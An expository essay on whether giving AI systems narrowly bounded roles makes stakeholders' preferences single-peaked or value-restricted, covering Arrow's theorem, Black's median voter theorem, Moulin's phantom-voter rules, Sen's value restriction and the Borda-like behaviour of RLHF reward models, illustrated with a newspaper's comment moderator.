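# Do narrowly bounded AI roles make stakeholders' preferences single-peaked or value-restricted?

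## Arrow's theorem and the proposal to give AI systems bounded roles

Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision. Its most famous result is an impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. Arrow showed that when a group has three or more options, no method of combining its members' rankings meets a short list of modest-looking requirements. He had welfare economics and voting in mind, but the theorem also bears on anyone who must choose one course of action for people who disagree, as developers of AI systems often must. For instance, a newspaper that uses an automatic moderator on its comment pages has to set it one way for all its readers.

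Some AI researchers have proposed that developers give each AI system a limited job and hold it to norms that the people affected have negotiated for that job, instead of building a system to satisfy everyone's preferences about everything. Limiting the job might align people's rankings enough that Arrow's theorem no longer applies, but that depends on how the rankings are structured.

### Rankings, majorities and a cycle

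An option is one of the ways an AI system could behave. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) points out that it is not obvious what an AI system's options are. They might be all the possible settings of a neural network's parameters, which nobody could rank, or the few sample answers a rater sees, or probability distributions over answers. A narrow job makes the options easier to identify, since it may come with a short list of policies that anyone can understand.

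A stakeholder is a person or group whose ranking of the options counts. Each ranking must be complete, meaning that it compares any two options (ties are allowed), and transitive, meaning that a stakeholder who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. A profile is the list of all the stakeholders' rankings. It does not include how strongly anyone feels, because Arrow saw no meaningful way to compare the intensity of different people's preferences.

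The obvious way to combine rankings is to compare each pair of options and see which one more stakeholders prefer. The results make up the majority relation. An option that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who discovered in 1785 that there may not be one.

Suppose the newspaper's moderator can run at light (L), medium (M) or heavy (H) strictness, and three stakeholders rank the settings from best to worst. The first cares most about open discussion and ranks them LMH. The second wants abuse removed and ordinary rudeness left alone, but would rather remove too much than too little, and ranks them MHL. The third ranks them HLM. He thinks the medium setting is worst because nobody knows what will get through, while a strict forum is civil and a lax one is free.

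| Vote | LMH | MHL | HLM | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L against M | L | M | L | L wins 2–1 |
| M against H | M | M | H | M wins 2–1 |
| H against L | L | H | H | H wins 2–1 |

Light beats medium, medium beats heavy, and heavy beats light. This is a Condorcet cycle, and the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) has the same form. Whichever setting the newspaper adopts, two of the three stakeholders would prefer another. Holding the votes in sequence, with the winner of the first facing the remaining setting, does not help, because whoever sets the order picks the outcome. Heavy wins if the first vote is between light and medium, light wins if it is between medium and heavy, and medium wins if it is between heavy and light.

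Each of the three rankings is perfectly coherent, and all three people are thinking about the same narrow job.

### Arrow's conditions

One might suspect that the fault lies with majority voting and that a cleverer method would do better. Arrow's approach was to write down what any acceptable method should be like and then ask which methods qualify. Let a rule be any procedure that takes a profile and returns a collective, or "social", comparison of the options. Arrow's conditions, in the form that has since become standard, are these:

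1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule returns a result for every logically possible profile.
2. *Social ordering.* The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties, and so never a cycle.
3. *Weak Pareto.* If every stakeholder strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x strictly above y.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If two profiles agree on how each stakeholder ranks x against y, the social ranking of x against y is the same for both.
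5. *Non-dictatorship.* There is no stakeholder whose strict preferences the social ranking follows for every pair of options in every profile.

The fourth condition is the hardest to grasp. Suppose the first stakeholder changes her mind about medium strictness, and her ranking goes from LMH to MLH. She still prefers L to H, so if no one else's ranking changes, the social ranking of L and H must stay the same.

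Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of stakeholders, at least two. Majority voting meets the last three conditions, but in the moderation example it fails on social ordering. How often it fails depends on which profiles occur. The Stanford entry counts 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed, which gives 13³ = 2,197 profiles for three people. Without ties, there are six rankings and 216 profiles, of which only 12 produce a cycle. Those 12 still matter because unrestricted domain allows no exceptions, and nothing guarantees that all 216 profiles are equally likely among actual people.

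A newspaper needs to choose only one of the three settings, not rank them all, but Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's holds for rules that only pick a winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates Arrow's theorem with an AI model's possible outputs as the options. In 2023, Mishra applied the theorem to the training of language models and used it to argue for aligning systems narrowly.

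### Giving up one condition

The five conditions cannot all hold, and Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson of the literature to be that independence is the one to weaken. Many rules then become available, but they can pick different winners. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, the majority relation cycles, and the winner depends on the rule. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and it ranks C first with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and ranks A first. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority and ranks B first.

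That lesson assumes that the rule must still handle every profile. The alternative is to give up unrestricted domain and keep the other four conditions. A domain restriction does this by ruling out some profiles, so the rule only has to handle the rest. Arrow required unrestricted domain because he wanted a rule that one could specify without knowing anything beforehand about people's tastes. When we do know something about their tastes, the condition demands too much. For example, if selfish people are dividing a pie, the rule doesn't need to handle someone who prefers a smaller slice.

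The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an artificial case in which three people vote and it is known in advance that at least two of them will always have the same ranking. Majority voting returns the shared ranking, so it never cycles. It also has no dictator, provided each person disagrees with both of the others in some admissible profile. Arrow's formal conditions need some care on a restricted domain like this one. If one of the three always copies another, he is never outvoted, so he counts as a "dictator" in Arrow's sense even though he leads nobody.

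Avoiding Arrow's impossibility result does not require people to agree fully. Two weaker restrictions, Duncan Black's single-peakedness and Amartya Sen's value restriction, have been central to the theory. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) already applies this approach to AI benchmarks, where several criteria each rank the competing models. It rejects unrestricted domain as unreasonable in that setting and looks for well-behaved domains, including single-peaked ones. But benchmark criteria are quite different from newspaper readers, so structure in the criteria's rankings is not evidence of structure in readers' preferences.

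Limiting an AI system's options does not limit how stakeholders can rank the options that remain. Arrow's unrestricted domain condition concerns the variety of preferences over a fixed set of options, however few. If an AI moderator has only three settings, three stakeholders who rank them without ties can still form all 216 preference profiles, including the 12 that produce majority cycles.

### The role-based proposal

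The fullest statement of the case for limited jobs comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values, and on their diagnosis the field has mostly equated values with preferences. For a system that affects many people, this suggests aggregating everyone's preferences and maximising the total. The usual justification is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system all obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system respects unanimous preferences, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

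U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

This framework differs from Arrow's because it uses numerical utilities, and choosing the weights requires comparing different people's utilities, which Arrow declined to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such comparisons need a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide, that nobody could carry out the optimisation, and that no developer who could realistically build such a system has an incentive to build it impartially.

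Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to how developers already aggregate preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to score well by those predictions. This combines many raters' judgements into one predicted score, whether or not anyone planned to aggregate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the procedure is equivalent to the Borda count, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Current practice therefore already violates one of Arrow's conditions, though perhaps few developers think of it that way.

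They propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, negotiated by stakeholders, instead of aggregate preferences. For example, self-driving cars should obey the rules of the road, and assistants should avoid harmful language. Stakeholders can settle the norms for one system at a time or for a whole class of systems in advance, and they need to agree only on high-level requirements, leaving the details of training to others. The result would be many AI systems under many sets of norms, rather than the single system serving humanity's combined preferences that aggregationists imagine. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) similarly ground AI systems' decisions in agreement among people whose values diverge.

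A bounded role is a job for an AI system, with a stated purpose, a limited set of decisions and standards for doing the job well. For the newspaper's moderator, the purpose is to keep the comment pages fit for discussion, and the decisions are whether to publish each comment or hold it back. A standard is one respect in which people judge performance in the role, such as accuracy, safety or privacy, and a role may well have several.

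The third term, goodness-of-a-kind judgement, is from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. It is a judgement of how well something does a given job, as opposed to how much one wants it all things considered. A reader may grant that the heavy setting is good moderation and still wish the newspaper would not moderate at all. Raters in RLHF usually make such judgements, since they are asked how well an answer follows the instructions or how harmless it is. These judgements can differ from preferences in either direction. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, yet they might think it ought not to once legal and moral considerations are included.

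### What the role would have to do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that a bounded role makes stakeholders' rankings single-peaked or value-restricted, and they mention neither restriction, nor Arrow's theorem, in their argument. They do claim that people can usually weigh their own values against each other in a narrow context, and that agreement on norms is likely to be "far easier" than agreement on one ranking of all consequences. The first claim implies a complete ranking for each stakeholder, which is the input Arrow's theorem requires, but it doesn't address how different stakeholders' rankings relate to each other. The second claim only compares agreement on norms with agreement on a single ranking of all consequences, which is very hard to reach.

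They expect people to differ even in their goodness-of-a-kind judgements. They warn that when raters disagree about whether a text is harmful, a simple majority can be badly wrong, because most raters may be insensitive to some forms of discrimination. They suggest choosing raters from the people the harm would affect most, or even giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. These measures would have little point if the role had already aligned the rankings.

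A defender of the proposal could argue, with some justification, that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the stakeholders are to negotiate, not vote. Under the simplest form of agreement, one setting ranks above another only if every stakeholder prefers it. This rule works for any profile and satisfies weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship. It gives up part of Arrow's social ordering requirement, because "neither is above the other" no longer has to be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that any rule that relaxes Arrow's conditions in only this way gives a veto to every member of some group. These vetoes can lead to deadlock. In the moderation example, the three stakeholders are divided on all three pairs, so no setting ranks above any other and the newspaper is left without an answer.

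Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind norms that nobody can *reasonably* reject, so mere stubbornness would not count. But it is hard to see why disliking half-measures would be unreasonable. They also observe that where a system hardly affects outsiders, disagreement does little harm and each party can run its own system. A newspaper could partly apply this by letting each reader choose a comment filter, but a person defamed in a comment has a stake in what other readers see.

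The remaining question concerns a given bounded role, a given group of stakeholders, and three or more options within the role. When the stakeholders rank the options by how well each does the job, does the role exclude enough of the possible profiles that every remaining one is single-peaked or value-restricted? The same question applies when they rank the options by what they want all things considered, and the answer may differ. The definition of a bounded role does not settle either question. It limits what the system decides and states what the system is for, but the third stakeholder can accept both and still complete the cycle by ranking the options HLM.

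## Single-peaked preferences

The economist Duncan Black found the best-known way to rule out majority cycles. In a 1948 paper on committees, he supposed that the options lie along a line, that each member has a favourite point on it, and that members like an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Black expected this pattern in some practical decisions, and Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, gives the legal school-leaving age as an example. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, add tax rates, prices and the thermostat in a shared house. A politician whose first choice of income tax rate is 20%, for example, would be unlikely to prefer 70% to 40%.

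The newspaper moderator's strictness dial looks much like a thermostat, but one of the three stakeholders ranked its settings HLM. Whether that ranking violates Black's condition depends on exactly how the condition is defined.

### One axis for everyone

An axis is an ordering of the options from left to right. A ranking is single-peaked on an axis if, of any two options on the same side of the favourite, the one nearer the favourite ranks higher. A profile is single-peaked if there is some axis on which every stakeholder's ranking is single-peaked. "Left" and "right" are purely geometrical here. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List 2002) explains that the axis could run from most urban to most rural, or from most secular to most religious, as long as the same axis works for everyone.

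The definition uses only the order of the options and does not restrict how someone compares two options on opposite sides of the favourite. Suppose the moderator has five strictness levels, from 1 (lightest) to 5 (heaviest). A stakeholder whose favourite is level 3 must rank 2 above 1 and 4 above 5, but she may rank the levels 3-2-4-1-5 or 3-4-5-2-1. In the second ranking, she prefers the heaviest setting to the one just below her favourite. Six rankings have their peak at level 3, four at level 2, four at level 4, and one each at levels 1 and 5, for a total of 16 out of 120 possible rankings. In general, m options allow 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings on a given axis.

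This rules out many rankings once the axis is fixed, but any single ranking is single-peaked on *some* axis, because the options can be arranged from that person's best to worst. As List points out, the condition has content only when applied to several people's rankings together. It therefore does not test any individual's rationality.

Equivalently, preferences are single-peaked on the axis if, for any three options a, b and c in that order along it, nobody ranks b below both a and c. This definition is often easier to use. Elkind and colleagues note that Arrow stated the condition in essentially this way in 1951.

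The two definitions agree. Suppose first that a ranking is single-peaked and b lies between a on the left and c on the right. If b is the favourite, it ranks above both. If the favourite lies to the left of b, then b is nearer to it than c is, so b ranks above c. Likewise, if the favourite lies to the right of b, b ranks above a. Now suppose instead that a ranking has no valleys and b lies between the favourite and some further option a. The favourite ranks above b. If a also ranked above b, b would be a valley, so b must rank above a, as single-peakedness requires.

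The no-valley form gives a quick test. An option that somebody ranks last must sit at one end of the axis, since anywhere else it would be a valley between its neighbours. An axis has two ends, so at most two options can come last in a single-peaked profile. In the moderation example, heavy is last in LMH, light in MHL and medium in HLM, so the profile is not single-peaked on any axis.

With three options, a profile is single-peaked exactly when it passes the test, because an option that nobody ranks last can go in the middle. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014) gives the example of an election with one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing candidate, where preferences are single-peaked exactly when no voter ranks the centrist last. With four or more options, a profile can pass the test without being single-peaked. If one stakeholder ranks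 four options D-A-B-C and another ranks them D-C-B-A, only A and C come last, so they would have to be the two ends. But whether B goes between A and D or between D and C, one of the stakeholders ranks B below the options on both sides of it, which single-peaked preferences don't allow.

### Why the median favourite wins

If an odd number of stakeholders with a single-peaked profile are lined up by where their favourites fall on the axis, the median stakeholder is the one in the middle. Black's theorem, now known as the median voter theorem, is that this person's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote.

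To prove this, let m be the median favourite and x any option to its left. The median stakeholder and everyone whose favourite lies further right prefer m to x, because m is either their favourite or lies between x and their favourite. They make up at least (n + 1)/2 of the n stakeholders, which is a strict majority. If x lies to the right of m, the same argument applies to the median stakeholder and everyone whose favourite lies further left.

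Suppose five stakeholders have their favourites at levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5 of the moderation dial. The median favourite is level 3. The columns below show how each stakeholder votes, and the favourites alone decide every entry but one:

| Vote | Favourite 1 | Favourite 2 | Favourite 3 | Favourite 5 | Favourite 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 1 | 1 | either | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 wins 3–2 or 4–1 |
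| 3 against 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 wins 3–2 |
| 3 against 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 wins 3–2 |
| 3 against 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 wins 3–2 |

Level 3 wins every vote, although only one person ranks it first and two people rank level 5 first.

Arrow's social ordering condition requires the whole majority relation to be transitive, which is more than having a winner. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of stakeholders, the relation is transitive. Suppose instead that it formed a cycle through three options. One of them, b, lies between the other two on the axis. Let a be the option that beats b, and let c be the option that b beats, so that c beats a. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so someone prefers both c to a and a to b. That person ranks b last of the three even though it lies between a and c, which contradicts single-peakedness. Majority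 voting therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

Elkind and colleagues also show that the majority ranking is itself single-peaked on the same axis, though it may be a ranking that nobody holds. If the five stakeholders rank the levels 1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1, 3-2-1-4-5 and (two of them) 5-4-3-2-1, the majority ranking is 3-2-4-5-1. The median stakeholder gets her favourite, level 3, but the majority prefers level 4 to level 1 and she doesn't.

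With an even number of stakeholders, the result weakens because votes can tie. Suppose a sixth person joins whose favourite is also level 5. The two middle favourites are now 3 and 5, and levels 3, 4 and 5 all tie, so no option beats every other. According to Vlek, Black left such ties to the committee's chair. Ties can also break transitivity. If two people rank three settings medium, light, heavy and two rank them heavy, medium, light, then light ties with heavy and heavy ties with medium, yet all four people prefer medium to light. Strict victories still never form a cycle. Adding one fixed ballot that is single-peaked on the same axis makes the number of votes odd and restores the full result.

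### Moulin's theorem on honest reporting

A rule is of little use if people gain by misreporting what they want. Economists call a rule strategyproof if it never rewards a false report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if every profile is possible and at least three options can win, every strategyproof rule that picks a single winner is a dictatorship.

On a single-peaked domain the median rule is strategyproof. In the group of five where level 3 wins, the stakeholder whose favourite is level 2 cannot gain by misreporting it. If he claims to want level 1, the median stays at 3. If he claims 4 or 5, the median moves up to that level, further from what he wants. Averaging the favourites would give him a reason to exaggerate. On a dial that allows fractions, the average is 3.2, and he could pull it down to 3 by claiming to want level 1.

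In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the rules that share this property. Fix the axis in advance. Suppose that a rule treats all stakeholders alike, never picks an option when everyone prefers some other, and never rewards a false report. Moulin proved that any such rule must work as follows, and that every rule of this form qualifies:

outcome = median of (the n reported favourites and n − 1 fixed positions)

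Elkind and colleagues describe the fixed positions as the votes of "phantom voters", whose ballots the designer fills in before anyone reports. Five stakeholders need four phantoms. With two phantoms at level 1 and two at level 5, the phantoms cancel out and the rule picks the ordinary median, which is level 3 here. With all four at level 1, it picks the lightest reported favourite, level 1. With three at level 1 and one at level 5, it picks the second lightest, level 2. If all four phantoms are at level 2, the moderator stays at level 2 unless all five stakeholders want it stricter or all five want it lighter, so any one stakeholder can veto a change.

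None of these rules gives anyone a reason to lie, but they treat the same five people quite differently. A newspaper that adopts one has to decide how much support a stricter or lighter setting needs, and Moulin's theorem doesn't settle that. The theorem also requires a fixed axis. As Elkind and colleagues point out, if a rule worked out the axis from the ballots, a false report could change the axis.

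### Valleys, useless middles and opposite ends

On the obvious axis, with medium between light and heavy, the third stakeholder's ranking, HLM, is not single-peaked because it ranks the middle option last. With heavy in the middle, HLM is single-peaked but LMH is not. With light in the middle, only MHL fails. Each ranking fails on one of the three axes, and removing any one ranking leaves a single-peaked profile.

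The newspaper could hide the difficulty by asking people only for their favourite setting. The reports would be light, medium and heavy, and the median rule would pick medium. But two of the three stakeholders prefer light to medium, and the one whose favourite is heavy likes medium least. If he falsely reported light as his favourite, the median would move to light, his second choice. More generally, Conitzer considers requiring people to report single-peaked rankings, or framing the issue so that such rankings become likely. He calls the merits of both debatable, and requiring such rankings forces some people to misreport what they want.

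If even one person's preferences fall and then rise again along the axis, the whole profile fails the condition, though this does not necessarily produce a cycle. List cites studies by Niemi and by Tullock and Campbell, which found that majority voting is likely to give consistent results even if only 75% of people, or somewhat fewer, share an axis.

Numerical options do not guarantee single-peakedness either. Suppose the newspaper must decide how long its moderator holds a suspicious comment before publishing it, and the options are no hold (L), one hour (M) and two days (H). Some readers may find one hour useless because it is long enough to disrupt a live conversation but too short for a human editor to look at the comment. If all the stakeholders rank one hour last, the profile is still single-peaked on an axis that puts one hour at the end. If they disagree about it, the profile may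 not be single-peaked on any axis. For example, one person may like no hold best and two days least, another may like one hour best and no hold least, and a third may like two days best and one hour least. These are the same rankings as before, LMH, MHL and HLM.

On a longer scale, the worst point may differ from person to person. Elkind and colleagues give the example of people who each want a polluting factory as far as possible from their own home. Such preferences are single-caved, meaning that reversing every ranking makes them single-peaked. They need not be single-peaked on any axis before that reversal, because three different sites may come last. Reversing every ranking also reverses every majority result, so for an odd number of people single-caved preferences cannot produce a cycle either. Black's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a transitive majority relation,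 and Sen's value restriction covers both patterns.

Stakeholders can have single-peaked preferences and still be in bitter conflict. Suppose that 51 stakeholders rank the five levels 1-2-3-4-5 and 50 rank them 5-4-3-2-1. The two rankings are exact opposites, but both are single-peaked on the same axis. Level 1 wins every pairwise vote by 51 to 50, and 50 people get the setting they like least. If one person in the majority switches to the opposite ranking, level 5 wins every pairwise vote instead. Level 3, which seems like the natural compromise, loses to the winning level in both cases.

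Conversely, people who agree about nearly everything can fail the condition. Imagine three stakeholders who rank 20 moderation policies and differ only over the order of the top three, which they rank LMH, MHL and HLM. They are unanimous on 187 of the 190 pairs, and still no policy beats all the others. The shape of a disagreement matters much more than its size. List reports that William Gehrlein measured how similar people's rankings were in different profiles and found that greater similarity helped to avoid cycles, but much less than one might have hoped. List distinguishes substantive agreement, where people want the same thing, from agreement "at a meta-level", where they agree on which dimension the issue is about. The 101 stakeholders might agree fully at the meta-level while the two camps have no substantive agreement with each other.

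### Preference training and the Borda count

A single-peaked profile has an orderly majority relation, but a rule that is not based on majority comparisons can still contradict it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* illustrates this with a colour example. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Nobody ranks red last, so the profile is single-peaked on the axis green, red, blue. The favourites along this axis are red, red, blue, blue and blue, so blue is the median favourite, and it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two.

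Under the Borda count, red gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 points, blue gets 3 × 2 = 6 and green gets 2 × 1 = 2, so red wins. If green is withdrawn, blue wins by 3 points to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The Borda count therefore violates independence even when preferences are single-peaked. One can defend red because everybody ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count's tendency to favour broad second-choice support over the wishes of a majority. But anyone who defends red this way has to explain why it should lose once green, which nobody ranks first, is withdrawn.

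The example matters for AI because RLHF behaves much like a Borda count. Its reward model, the one that learns to predict raters' judgements, gives each answer y a score r(y). Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers y to another answer z is

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If an answer wins more often in the data than the model predicts, raising its score improves the fit, so at the best fit each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. An answer's actual win rate against the other answers is its Borda score on a different scale, and answers with higher fitted scores have higher predicted win rates. The reward model therefore ranks the answers in Borda order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice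 Perspectives* (2026) also derives this result.

In the colour example, red wins 70% of its comparisons, blue 60% and green 20%. Fitting the formula to all 15 comparisons gives a probability of about 58% that a rater prefers red to blue, although 60% of the raters prefer blue. The fitted model has only one score for each colour, so it cannot match the results for all three pairs, and it scores red above blue because every rater prefers red to green. RLHF would therefore steer the language model towards red.

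This equivalence depends on how developers collect the comparisons. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* extends it to direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The chapter warns that the equivalence can fail in practice if developers sample some kinds of answer more often than others, if different groups of raters label different pairs, or if people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The last concern seems overstated, at least when the model can give every answer its own score and all pairs appear equally often. The colour rankings do not follow the formula, but the fitted scores are still in Borda order.

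*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports another qualification, from a result of Xiao and colleagues. If only one evaluator labels each pair, the training does favour a Condorcet winner when there is one, because no other answer can match the record of an answer that wins all of its comparisons. But the "majority" on each pair is then a single person. If one of the two people who prefer red happened to label the pair of red and blue, red would win that comparison in the data.

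A newspaper that trusted stakeholders' preferences to be single-peaked along the five-level dial could avoid the Borda count. A stakeholder who prefers level 3 to level 4 would then have a favourite at 3 or below, so the newspaper could find each stakeholder's favourite with at most three such questions. The median favourite would be the majority winner. Developers who train a chatbot on free-form answers can't use this method, because nobody has ordered the possible answers along an axis beforehand and each rater sees only a few of them.

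## Value restriction

By the mid-1960s, economists knew that several patterns of preference besides single-peakedness rule out majority cycles. One is the single-caved pattern, as when people each want a factory far from their own home. In *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, Sen (1966) proved that majority decisions are consistent under value restriction, a condition that is more general than any of these patterns and is defined without an axis.

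### Never first, never second or never third

A profile is value-restricted if, among any three options, there is at least one that stakeholders never rank first, never rank second, or never rank third when comparing only those three. For each set of three options, there are nine ways to meet this condition, one for each pairing of an option with a place, and each allows four of the six possible rankings.

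The familiar case is "never third". For example, if no stakeholder thinks medium strictness is the worst setting for the newspaper's moderator, the possible rankings are LMH, MLH, MHL and HML.

As an example of "never first", suppose the newspaper must choose between no hold, a one-hour hold and a two-day hold for a suspicious comment. If every reader's favourite is either no hold or two days, one hour is never first. Readers who favour no hold can still disagree about whether one hour is better than two days.

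To illustrate the "never second" condition, suppose the newspaper is choosing among its human editors and two competing AI moderators, A and B. Readers who distrust automation rank the editors first, and readers who find the editors slow and biased rank them last. If nobody ranks the editors between A and B, the profile is value-restricted. It need not be single-peaked, because any of the three options may come last, or single-caved, because any of them may come first.

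Single-peakedness implies "never third" for every three options, because the one in the middle of the axis is never the worst of the three. The converse is false, as the previous section's two stakeholders show. They rank four options D-A-B-C and D-C-B-A and have no common axis, yet they satisfy "never third" for every three options. Elkind and colleagues note that any two people do, since they can put at most two of the three options last.

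"Never third" therefore gives each set of three options its own axis, but these axes may not combine into a single one. Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, credits Ballester and Haeringer with finding the extra condition needed for that. No two people may rank three options in opposite orders while both ranking a fourth above the middle one. The two stakeholders here violate this condition, with A, B and C as the three options and D as the fourth.

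### Why the condition prevents cycles

Write L, M and H clockwise around a circle. The rankings LMH, MHL and HLM run clockwise, and LHM, MLH and HML run anticlockwise. Each of Sen's nine cases removes one clockwise ranking and one anticlockwise ranking:

| Missing rankings | LHM | MLH | HML |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMH | L never first | H never third | M never second |
| MHL | H never second | M never first | L never third |
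| HLM | M never third | L never second | H never first |

Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen’s possibility theorem on majority decisions*, use these nine cases to restate Sen's condition. The nine cells contain all nine cases, so three options pass exactly when at least one clockwise ranking and at least one anticlockwise ranking are missing. They fail when all three rankings of either kind are present, and three stakeholders who hold those rankings, one each, form a Condorcet cycle. A profile is therefore value-restricted if and only if no three stakeholders form a Condorcet cycle over any three options.

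A majority cycle in a large group requires three such people. Suppose that majorities prefer L to M, M to H, and H to L. Any two majorities of the same group share a member, so someone prefers both L to M and M to H, and therefore ranks the settings LMH. By the same argument, someone ranks them MHL and someone else HLM. These three people form a Condorcet cycle, so the profile is not value-restricted.

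When there are no ties, a longer cycle always contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument applies to longer cycles. With an odd number of stakeholders and no ties in anyone's ranking, the majority relation of a value-restricted profile is therefore transitive. Puppe notes that with an even number, strict victories also never form a cycle, although ties between options can make the majority relation intransitive.

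Sen's own theorem allows individuals to rank options equally, as people often do when they only sort policies into permitted and forbidden ones. Elsholtz and List treat two options tied at the top as each holding both first and second place. Their version of the theorem requires that, for every pair of options, an odd number of people have a preference between the two.

Checking the condition is easy but can take many steps. Twenty moderation policies give 1,140 sets of three to check. The preferences of the three stakeholders in the previous section who disagreed only about the order of their top three policies meet the condition on 1,139 of these sets and fail it on one, which is enough to leave them without a majority winner.

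### The weakest condition on a list of rankings

Suppose the newspaper knows which rankings its stakeholders might hold, but not how many people hold each one. A list of rankings is called a Condorcet domain if the majority relation is transitive whenever an odd number of stakeholders each hold a ranking from the list. Sen's theorem shows that every value-restricted list is a Condorcet domain. Sen and Pattanaik (1969), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for rational choice under majority decision*, established that value restriction is also necessary, so no weaker condition on the list guarantees transitivity.

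Elkind and colleagues prove the result for strict rankings by constructing a cycle. If a list is not value-restricted, it contains three rankings that form a Condorcet cycle over some three options, say LMH, MHL and HLM. Suppose that 50 stakeholders hold LMH, 50 hold MHL and one holds HLM. Light beats medium by 51 to 50, medium beats heavy by 100 to 1, and heavy beats light by 51 to 50. The same construction works for any odd number of stakeholders from three up, with one holding HLM and the rest split equally between LMH and MHL. Even if the third ranking is rare, the list can't be called safe without knowing how many people hold each ranking.

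A safe list can combine different kinds of restriction. Suppose the newspaper compares its human editors with an AI moderator set to light, medium or heavy. Every reader ranks the editors either above all three AI settings or below all three, and nobody ranks medium last of the three settings. This allows eight rankings. The list is safe because every set of three options either includes the editors, who are never second in it, or consists of the three settings, where medium is never last.

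Another reader might prefer a light AI moderator to human editors, but human editors to anything stricter, and so rank the options L-E-M-H. Her ranking forms a cycle over the editors, light and heavy with two rankings already on the list, E-H-M-L and H-M-L-E. Her view is reasonable, but a list that includes it no longer rules out majority cycles.

Safe lists also prevent a stakeholder from gaining by a false report, provided the newspaper accepts only ballots from the list. Suppose x is the majority winner and one stakeholder prefers y. She already supports y against x, so a false ballot cannot add to y's votes in that comparison. Option x still beats y, so y cannot become the winner. If she could submit a ranking from outside the list, she might create a cycle, and the result would then depend on how the newspaper breaks cycles.

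Sen and Pattanaik's result is about majority rule, not all the rules that Arrow's theorem covers. Puppe points out that non-dictatorial rules can meet Arrow's other conditions under much weaker restrictions on preferences, as Kalai and Muller showed in 1977. So a role that doesn't produce value restriction may still avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but the newspaper would have to use a rule other than majority voting.

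### Profiles that break the condition without a cycle

These results make value restriction necessary for a transitive majority relation only for lists of preference orders, where the number of voters holding each order can vary. In a single profile those numbers are fixed, and the majority relation can be transitive without value restriction. Elkind and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as an "if and only if" claim about single profiles.

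Suppose two stakeholders rank the moderator's settings LMH, two rank them MHL and one ranks them HLM. Light beats medium 3–2, medium beats heavy 4–1 and heavy beats light 3–2, so the majority preference is cyclic. Two more stakeholders then join with the ranking MLH. All three original rankings are still present, so the profile still violates value restriction. But medium now beats light 4–3 and heavy 6–1, and light beats heavy 4–3, so the majority ranking is MLH.

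The newcomers end the cycle because MLH is the exact reverse of HLM. Two people with opposite rankings cancel each other out in every pairwise vote, so only the surplus on each side matters. Define three net counts:

a = (number with LMH) − (number with HML)

b = (number with MHL) − (number with LHM)

c = (number with HLM) − (number with MLH)

The majority margins are then

L over M: a − b + c

M over H: a + b − c

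H over L: b + c − a

A cycle from L to M to H and back to L occurs exactly when all three margins are positive. Adding any two margins gives twice one of the net counts, so a, b and c must all be positive too. Each must also be smaller than the sum of the other two. The opposite cycle occurs when all three net counts are negative and their sizes meet the same requirement. In the group of five, the net counts are 2, 2 and 1, which produce the first cycle. The two newcomers end it by changing c from 1 to −1.

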